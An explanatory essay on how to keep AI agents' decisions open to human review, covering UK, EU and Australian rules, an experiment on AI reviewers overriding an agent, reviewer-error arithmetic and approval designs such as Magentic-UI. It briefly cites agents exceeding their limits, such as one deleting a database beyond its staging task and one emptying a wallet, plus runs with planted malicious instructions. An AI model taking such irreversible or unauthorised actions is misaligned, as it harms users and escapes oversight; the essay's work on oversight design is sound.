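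The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what would make human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) meaningful. The reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. The reviewer should do this for every decision, before the company applies it to anyone. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that happens long before any particular decision.

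In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clock flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. The manager with 600 refunds would probably fail this test, because he never sees the photographs.

The guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that its consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO expected to publish a final version that summer and a statutory code no earlier than 2027. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

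A solely automated decision need not be final in Dworkin's sense, which requires that nobody else could change it. The British test for sole automation is whether a person really took part in making the decision. Another of the ICO's examples is a bank whose system sets customers' credit limits in real time, with nobody looking at a case unless the customer challenges it. The ICO classes this as solely automated, but if the bank's staff can raise the limit after a challenge, the system's decision isn't final.

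The same Act has a test for the intelligence services that is closer to Dworkin's. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves 600 alerts a day without reading them still has the opportunity to reject each one, so nominal review might pass this test even though it should fail the general one.

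Neither test would have covered the deletion at PocketOS, because both concern decisions about people that significantly affect them. Where the general test does apply, companies seem to follow it unevenly. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* summarises what the regulator learned from more than 30 employers, who often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

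### One review, two amounts of authority

These laws assume that a real review is worth having. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (September 2026), Ali tested what happens when a reviewer's authority changes but its opinion stays the same. Both the agent and the reviewer were AI models.

In the main experiment, the agent had to choose one of seven policies for seven imaginary people, each with an ideal policy. As a rule, the choice had to stay within a set distance of what one protected person wanted. Among the policies that obeyed this rule, the agent was supposed to pick the one closest to everyone's wishes overall. Ali prepared 96 of these tasks and planted the agent's proposals, so that each task came up once with the best policy, once with a policy that broke the rule, and once with a policy that obeyed the rule but wasn't the best.

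The reviewer saw the same task and the proposal, then wrote a recommendation. Under *broad override*, the recommendation replaced the proposal whenever the software could read it. Under an *evidence gate*, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer had correctly shown that the proposal broke the protection rule and that the replacement didn't, which the software checked against the data. Ali applied both rules to the same review, so the reviewer's competence couldn't explain any difference in their results.

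When given broad authority, each of the two models made 85 of the 96 correct proposals worse. With the evidence gate, all 96 stayed unchanged. Ali points out that this was guaranteed, because nobody can correctly prove that a correct proposal breaks the rule. The experiment's main finding is therefore how much damage the models did without the gate.

When a proposal obeyed the rules but wasn't the best option, the gate also blocked any improvement to it. The policy reviewers seldom found such improvements, so blocking them did little harm. In a second set of 96 tasks, the models chose among portfolios of public projects. A portfolio had to fit a budget and serve enough of a protected group, and the best one gave the greatest public benefit. Reviewers were often good at finding a better portfolio in these tasks, but the gate blocked those improvements.

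The table shows how much the evidence gate changed the share of tasks ending in the best choice, in percentage points. A positive number means the gate raised the share.

| Agent's proposal | Policies, Qwen | Policies, Mistral | Portfolios, Qwen | Portfolios, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +88.5 | +88.5 | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Breaks a binding rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Obeys the rules but isn't the best | −2.1 | −6.3 | −51.0 | −87.5 |

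Under both arrangements, the agent had a duty to obey the protection rule first and then find the best policy. The gate just gave it the last word on everything except provable breaches of that rule, so nobody could correct it if it chose a poor but permitted policy.

### How often is the agent right to begin with?

Ali combines the results in an equation:

Δ = Σ πₛδₛ

Here *s* stands for the kind of proposal (correct, rule-breaking, or permitted but not the best), πₛ is the share of proposals of that kind, and δₛ is the difference the gate makes to them, as in the table. The gate's overall effect compared with broad override, Δ, is the sum of πₛδₛ over the three kinds.

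Suppose an agent choosing portfolios is right 80 percent of the time and otherwise makes a permitted but inferior choice. With Qwen as the reviewer, the gate gains about 37 points (0.8 × 59.4 − 0.2 × 51.0). If the agent is right only 20 percent of the time, the gate loses about 29 points (0.2 × 59.4 − 0.8 × 51.0). If no proposals break the rules, the gate does better when more than 46.2 percent of them are correct for Qwen, or 68.3 percent for Mistral. So a reviewer that should have broad authority over a poor agent may need much less over a good one.

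Ali also had the models make their own proposals on the policy tasks, so their results can be compared with and without review. Qwen got 8 of 96 exactly right by itself. Broad review corrected two of its mistakes but made seven of its eight correct answers wrong, so Qwen did better without it. The gate corrected one mistake and introduced none. Mistral got four right by itself. Broad review made all four wrong but corrected six others, and the gate changed nothing.

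In a follow-up with 48 tasks, Ali tested whether the reviewers had changed so many correct proposals because the form always asked them for a recommendation. This time they could retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate it. The option to retain helped only Qwen, which kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the protection rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, though it fixed the breach in 47 of the 48 rule-breaking proposals. Neither model ever escalated.

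These numbers are a poor basis for choosing a review system. The paper has a single author, and it tested two small models that ran on a laptop chip and were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The tasks were synthetic, with seven options and a known best answer, whereas a manager judging a refund has no such answer to check against. Each model also reviewed proposals from the same model, so the reviewer and the agent may have been prone to the same mistakes. The method does carry over, because any reviewer with the power to correct mistakes may also introduce them.

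### What about human reviewers?

The same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review then changes the share of right decisions by *ec* − (1 − *e*)*r*.

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 refund claims and gets 200 wrong. A manager reviews the decisions and corrects half of the mistakes, but he also wrongly reverses 2 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions. He fixes 100 decisions and spoils 196, so his review raises the number of mistakes from 200 to 296, even though he is right about most of the claims.

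He may still be worth having, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the 100 he corrects are payments that nobody could have recalled, and the 196 he wrongly overturns are valid refunds that customers receive a week late after complaining, the company probably gains. Refusing an action is often easier to undo than taking it, but not always. If an agent asks to pay a deposit by noon to keep a family's flat, a reviewer who wrongly refuses may lose them the flat for good.

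In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the two together did slightly worse on average than the better of them alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a person reviewing a better AI has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. But these experiments compare the team with its better member, so a team that did worse by that measure could still have done better than the AI alone.

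In *Magentic-UI*, a paper on software that lets people approve an agent's actions, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results in this literature to people relying on AI too much or too little. They also note that coding assistants have raised productivity in randomised trials, and that agents, unlike the older systems, can work on a task for hours and take irreversible actions. Results from radiologists reading single scans may therefore not apply to people supervising an agent for hours.

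The studies of agents' supervisors described earlier mostly measure *c*. In the experiment on permission requests, *c* was between 33 and 60 percent for requests that exceeded the agent's authority. That is a benefit, but its net value also depends on how many legitimate requests people refused. No participant exposed the hidden defect, so *c* was zero in that case, and a veto would not have helped because participants had no reason to use it.

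More information would sometimes improve a reviewer's decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes guidance from July 2025 that reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The manager could catch the mistake about the box by opening the photograph, but at five minutes a claim he could check only 96 of the day's 600 claims.

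### When only the blame moves

If a reviewer corrects nothing and spoils nothing, *c* and *r* are both zero, and the outcomes are the same as without him, except that his name is on them. This is purely nominal review, and it can be worse than no review if it reassures people that somebody is checking.

Ben Green made this criticism of governments in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that call for human oversight of public algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them. His survey predates today's agents and doesn't show that every reviewer fails. But if the marketplace's owner answered complaints about her agent by hiring a manager to click "approve", she would be lending it legitimacy in the same way. The manager would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed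 for decisions he had little control over.

A manager may approve everything because the agent is excellent or because he isn't reading, so the owner may not know that her review is nominal. She could find out by adding old claims with known answers to his queue, including a few photographs of boxes. If he approves those photographs too, he isn't catching the agent's mistakes.

The ICO's draft guidance also tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. A record that lists only names and clicks mainly helps the owner blame the manager. If it also shows how long the manager had for each claim and what he could see, the carpenter can use it against the owner.

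## Which decisions should an agent be allowed to make final, and how can the rest be kept open to review?

Checking everything an AI agent does would remove most of the point of having one. In a study of Magentic-UI, a prototype in which people approve an agent's actions, one participant told Mozannar and colleagues that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". The participant was also uneasy about software acting unpredictably on their behalf, so they presumably still wanted someone to check some of its actions.

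### Reasons to let a decision stand

Reviewers cost money and have limited attention. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe an AI system for corporate security teams, which they say receive 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false alarms.

Waiting for human approval can also do harm. An intruder who breaks into one computer on a company's network can use stolen passwords to reach others. SENTINEL-RL takes a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a written recommendation on an analyst's screen. The paper's abstract includes human approval in that time, but its breakdown stops when the recommendation appears. If the analyst is asleep, the intruder may have until morning to reach more computers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, also lists speed and scale among the benefits of agents.

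Finality also settles disputes quickly, which is why Hart's players made their scorer's rulings final. If a marketplace let customers and sellers reopen a dispute over a cracked table whenever one of them was unhappy, it might never settle the dispute. Other people also need to know what they can rely on. A shop can send out a kettle as soon as an instant payment arrives, because nobody can recall the money. If the buyer could cancel the payment for 30 days, a careful shop would wait 30 days or charge more.

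Most of these reasons don't require the agent's own decision to be final from the moment it acts. An agent can cut off a suspicious computer at 3 a.m., and an analyst can still reconnect it at 8. A dispute can end just as well if a manager gives the last answer, or if the agent's answer becomes final after a week without complaint. The shop selling the kettle does need the payment to be final immediately, but a person could still approve it beforehand. The cost of review is the only reason to have nobody look at a decision at all, and how good a reason it is depends on how serious the agent's mistakes are.

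### Can better instructions replace a reviewer?

A company might try to avoid paying a reviewer by giving the agent clearer instructions, such as "ask before you delete anything". *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested this approach with seven AI models in simulated office work, such as paying bonuses and managing databases. In 120 scenarios, the agent still needed information, confirmation that an earlier step had worked, or the user's permission before it could properly act. In another 24, it had everything it needed. The study compared agents with no guidance about pausing, agents with a standing instruction to pause when something was missing, and agents whose tool calls were first checked by software.

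Of the scenarios in which the models should have stopped, they stopped in 51 to 80 percent without the standing instruction, 63 to 83 percent with it, and 88 to 91 percent with the checking software.

The instruction also made some models less likely to carry out actions they were authorised to take. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorised actions with no guidance, 1 with the instruction, and 22 with the checking software. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 11 to 15 with the instruction, and also reached 22 with the software. So a company can't predict the effect of such an instruction without testing it on the model it uses.

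This was a small simulation, and the stronger models released since may well follow standing instructions more reliably. But Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait when the software shortened their conversation, and better wording would not have prevented that. An agent can also misapply a clear instruction that it has read, just as umpires get calls wrong at second base even though the rule about runners and balls is plain.

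The checking software used a second AI model, not a human reviewer, to read the conversation and judge whether the user had agreed to that particular action. Its advantage over an instruction was that it could hold the action back until the user agreed.

Review can't repair a bad instruction. Suppose a shop tells its agent to pay refunds only to customers who send a photograph of the damage. A customer whose parcel never arrived has no damage to photograph, so the agent refuses her claim. A manager who checks the refusal against the rule will find it correct, as he will for every lost parcel. If he pays her out of sympathy, he has replaced the shop's rule with his own, and a customer who gets a stricter manager still receives nothing. The shop needs to rewrite the rule, and a record of how often managers override the agent, and why, would help it notice the problem.

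### Who can still change the decision, and for how long?

A company can keep an agent's decisions open in several ways.

| Design | Who has the last word | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The person who approves | The approval |
| Staged changes | Whoever publishes the change | Publication |
| Delayed effect | Anyone who can cancel | The end of the delay |
| Snapshot with undo | Anyone who can restore the saved copy | The copy expires, or later work makes it unsafe to restore |
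| Compensation | The agent on the act, a person on the remedy | The act is final at once, and the remedy stays open until the company settles the claim |
| Autonomy only for reversible actions | A person | The undo expires for a reversible action, or a person approves an irreversible one |

With **approval before action**, the agent does nothing until a person agrees. This seems the safest option, but it fails when people approve requests without checking them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want each request to name the exact action and its key details, so that users aren't "clicking through a vague warning". A manager is more likely to stop and check a request that reads "Refund $4,000 for a dining table; the photo shows a closed box" than one that reads "Are you sure?"

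Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The company's coding agent therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user approves a whole plan before the agent acts and can still step in later. This works best if the plan settles the details that matter, but plans can be short. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on four sets of tasks, and in three of them the median plan had two steps. On one of those three, a successful task took a median of 114 seconds, with an action about every five seconds, so a user who approves a two-step plan may be approving about 20 actions they haven't seen.

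**Staged changes** let a reviewer see the finished work. For example, the agent edits a draft of a web page, and an editor compares the draft with the live page before publishing it. This fails if the agent can also reach the live system, as an agent at PocketOS could even though its job was in the staging environment. The copy may also differ from the real system. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe testing each containment measure on a simulated copy of the company's network, to catch mistakes such as cutting off a server that every other computer depends on. The simulation can reveal that mistake only if its builders included the dependence.

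**A delay** takes less attention than approval, because nobody has to do anything about correct decisions. Railway's 48-hour wait before deleting a volume works this way. But silence counts as consent, so if the only person who would recognise a mistake is on holiday, the decision becomes final without anyone having considered it. A delay therefore works only if someone is told about the pending action and the action can wait.

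**A snapshot** lets the action take effect immediately and keeps a copy of the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi require the software to confirm it has the copy before the agent acts. When they made copying impossible in their file tests, the software blocked the edit every time. But restoring the copy may erase a colleague's later work, and it cannot unsend an email.

**Compensation** leaves the agent's decision standing. If an agent buys a traveller a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, her employer can pay for another ticket, but the first purchase is still final. This is fine where money makes up for the mistake, but not where the person who lost out never finds out and so never complains. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should ask before taking such actions or work within a budget that someone has approved in advance. A budget limits the total loss, whereas a limit of $20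 per gift does little if the agent can send 10,000 gifts.

**Limiting autonomy to reversible actions** combines several of these designs. Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort their system's actions into three tiers. The system can gather information freely, but it can take reversible measures, such as quarantining an inbox, only after a second AI agent has checked the reasoning, and irreversible measures only after an analyst approves them. It must also write a rollback script, a short program to undo the action, for everything it proposes.

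The weak point is how Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort actions by reversibility. They call disconnecting a computer irreversible, although someone can normally reconnect it, and cutting off a user's live session reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work. They seem to have sorted partly by how much disruption an action causes, which is sensible but is a different test from reversibility. They are also inconsistent about the middle tier, since elsewhere they write that any change to the network needs a person's approval. The system's rollback scripts don't prove that people can undo its actions, and the reported tests measured speed and intruder detection, not whether the scripts worked.

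### Ordering a pizza with Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, which comes from Microsoft Research, has an approval system designed for irreversible actions. It works in two stages:

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), maybe irreversible (such as clicking a button) or never irreversible (such as scrolling).
2. When the agent proposes an action, the software checks the label. It carries out a "never" action at once and asks the user to approve or reject an "always" action. For a "maybe" action, a separate language model acts as a judge and decides whether the user has to approve.

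The judge is needed because one label can't fit every click. When an agent orders a pizza, "Add to cart" and "Place order" are both button clicks, but only "Place order" spends money. If the agent had to ask the user before every click, the interruptions would be unbearable, but if it never had to ask, it could buy things without approval.

The user makes the final decision on every action that reaches her. But if the judge wrongly lets "Place order" through, the agent's decision takes effect and she never learns that there was something to refuse. If the developer wrongly labels an action "always", the user only gets an unnecessary question, whereas if it is wrongly labeled "never", neither the judge nor the user sees it before it happens. A careful developer would therefore label doubtful cases "maybe" or "always".

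Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a Hawaiian pizza. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to the cart, but participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had just asked for. Four wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting an action, which makes sense, because someone who sees the wrong topping wants to correct the order rather than cancel it.

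The study is too small to show how often people in general would want to be asked, and it doesn't show how well the judge distinguishes risky clicks from harmless ones. The researchers' automated performance tests don't show this either, because the system ran without a user and approved all its own actions.

### What is a review worth?

Suppose a company's agent makes a mistake in 2 percent of its actions, and each mistake costs $500. A reviewer who checked every action beforehand would catch 80 percent of the mistakes but wrongly block 1 percent of the correct actions. Each review costs $3 in the reviewer's time, and each wrongly blocked action costs $40 in delays and complaints. A company could replace these invented numbers with its own.

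Per action, the review saves:

0.02 × 0.80 × $500 = $8.00

and it costs:

$3.00 + (0.98 × 0.01 × $40) = $3.39

So the company gains about $4.61 per action by reviewing. In general, review pays for itself if

*ecL* > *k* + (1 − *e*)*rh*

where *e*, *c* and *r* are the rates of mistakes, catches and wrongful blocks, as in the earlier calculation about reviewers' errors. *L* is the loss from a mistake, *k* the cost of a review, and *h* the cost of wrongly blocking an action.

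Suppose that every action already waits 24 hours before taking effect, and that people cancel enough of the bad ones to avoid 95 percent of the losses. A mistake then costs $25 on average instead of $500. Adding a reviewer would save only 0.02 × 0.80 × $25 = $0.40 per action and would still cost $3.39. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would save only 0.02 × $25 = $0.50 per action.

This assumes that someone notices nearly every mistake within 24 hours. If people noticed only half of them in time, and avoided 95 percent of the loss on those, an average mistake would cost $262.50. Review would then save $4.20 per action, which is more than it costs. The break-even point is when the delay prevents about 58 percent of losses. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the delay, including the wages of anyone who watches the queue.

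#### One mistake for $98,010

Averages are a poor guide when a few mistakes cause most of the losses. In 10,000 actions, this agent makes 200 mistakes, which together cost $100,000. Each might cost $500, or 199 might cost $10 each and one $98,010. The average is $500 either way, so the formula gives the same answer. But a company with $50,000 in the bank could survive any one of the $500 mistakes, while the $98,010 mistake would ruin it. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of mistakes might still miss that one.

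The company might also not know that the large mistake is possible. If it happens once in 10,000 actions on average, a trial of 1,000 actions has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. From such a trial, the company would estimate that mistakes cost $10 each and that a review saves 16 cents.

It therefore makes sense to consider the worst possible mistake as well as the average one. A checkpoint on transfers above $1,000 would have let through Lobstar Wilde's usual gifts of a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens but stopped the transfer that emptied the wallet. The software would have had to calculate the value from the number of tokens in the transfer, though, because the agent's own estimate was about $300.

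The formula should also include other people's losses. When the marketplace's agent refunded the price of an undamaged table, the carpenter lost $4,000 and the marketplace lost nothing directly. If the marketplace's owner had counted only her own losses, she would have seen no reason to review the agent's decisions.

On this reasoning, an agent can reasonably make a decision final if even its worst mistake would be small and the people affected could be compensated, or if waiting for a person would probably do more harm than the agent's mistakes would. A $20 gift to a customer meets the first condition. Deleting the only copy of a company's database meets neither, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

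### Almost as many questions as before

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether a checkpoint that distinguishes between kinds of change would interrupt people less than a rule that asks before every change. They counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent to ask for approval in 1,209 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, on ordinary benchmark tasks.

A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have produced 1,895 approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi's system, which uses reversibility classes and is stricter about sending data out once the agent has read something, would have produced 1,904. Both totals come to about 1.6 requests per run. The counts were the same in 1,196 runs, and their system produced more requests in nine and fewer in four. Waghmare and Sufi accept that these results don't support the idea that their system reduces the number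 of approvals.

The likely reason is that the system asks about everything except reading and changes that the agent could exactly restore. Few of the changes in these tasks seem to have been exactly restorable, so the system asked about nearly all of them. Saving copies beforehand reduced the number of requests in ordinary runs only from 1,904 to 1,903. Across all the recordings, including those with planted malicious instructions, 15 of the 59 additions to files met the conditions for saving a copy, and only one of those 15 was in an ordinary run.

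Asking only about high-severity actions would have meant asking 1,087 times, 43 percent less often than under the simple rule. In the runs with planted instructions, the researchers could identify 29 harmful actions. The high-severity rule would have stopped nine of them, the simple rule 18, and the researchers' own system all 29. The system's improvement over the simple rule came entirely from how the researchers treated visits to web pages.

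All these figures are projections. Nobody received any of the requests, and a refusal early in a run could have changed what the agent did afterwards. The recordings also come from a single model.

Even so, the replay shows that selective checkpoints can be frequent. Waghmare and Sufi's system would have stopped the agent at more than one call in five (1,904 of 8,761), whereas in Anthropic's sample of real use, a checkpoint on irreversible calls alone would stop an agent at about one call in 125. The tasks were different, and the system's rule was also broader because it covers actions that people could compensate for or reverse with some effort.

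Sorting the same tools more finely therefore won't reduce interruptions much if the company still wants to be asked about most of the resulting classes. It has to let the agent do more without asking, for example by giving it a budget for actions that money can put right, or change the tools so that more mistakes are easy to undo, as Railway did with deletions. It can also consider how much harm an action could do, since few people would want to approve every appointment reminder.

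### What the current rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. It requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*, annotated copy). Among other things, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text).

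These powers suit a system that gives advice. If software recommends rejecting a job applicant, a recruiter can ignore the recommendation. If an agent sends the rejection itself, the recruiter can retract it the next day, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. A stop button likewise can't undo what the agent has already done. Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it doesn't guarantee that they can do so in time. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, it doesn't require anyone to approve a decision in advance.

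The act's preamble comes closer to a rule about checkpoints. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage saying that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that the system cannot override. A payment limit in the bank's software would meet that description, but a sentence in a prompt hardly would. Recitals help courts interpret the law but don't create duties of their own.

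Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The general start date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. This amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably have to meet the 2027 date. A shop's refund agent or a coding agent like the one at PocketOS would usually fall outside these categories.

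Australia's standard explicitly mentions irreversible actions. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced it in June and expects government bodies that use agents to apply it alongside an existing standard for AI. The standard requires human oversight, including "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions". But agencies may have a person either in the loop or "on the loop", watching the system run and intervening when needed. An official who is only watching will usually be too late to stop a single irreversible command, so an agency would also need a checkpoint or a delay for such commands.

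The same standard requires agencies to design fail-safes, such as automatic rollbacks, and to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. But the Digital Transformation Agency says only that they "should" maintain approvals for high-impact tools and ensure that agents can't bypass them. These priorities seem backwards for irreversible actions, because an approval that the agent can't bypass could prevent such an action, while a kill switch only stops what the agent would do next.

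Besides checkpoints, Singapore's framework recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective, according to the copy on compliancehub.wiki (2026).

Anthropic's published practice leaves much of this choice to users. In some of its products, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Anthropic's example is a user who lets Claude read her calendar but wants to approve invitations before they are sent. The company also trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions. That training may improve the agent's decisions, but like an instruction, it doesn't give anyone else the power to reject them.

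*Trustworthy agents in practice* contains no separate rule for irreversible actions, so whether the agent makes the final decision on them depends largely on the user's permission settings. A user who chooses "always allow" for invitations, perhaps because she is tired of approving them one by one, lets the agent make the final decision on every invitation, including one sent to the wrong 300 people.
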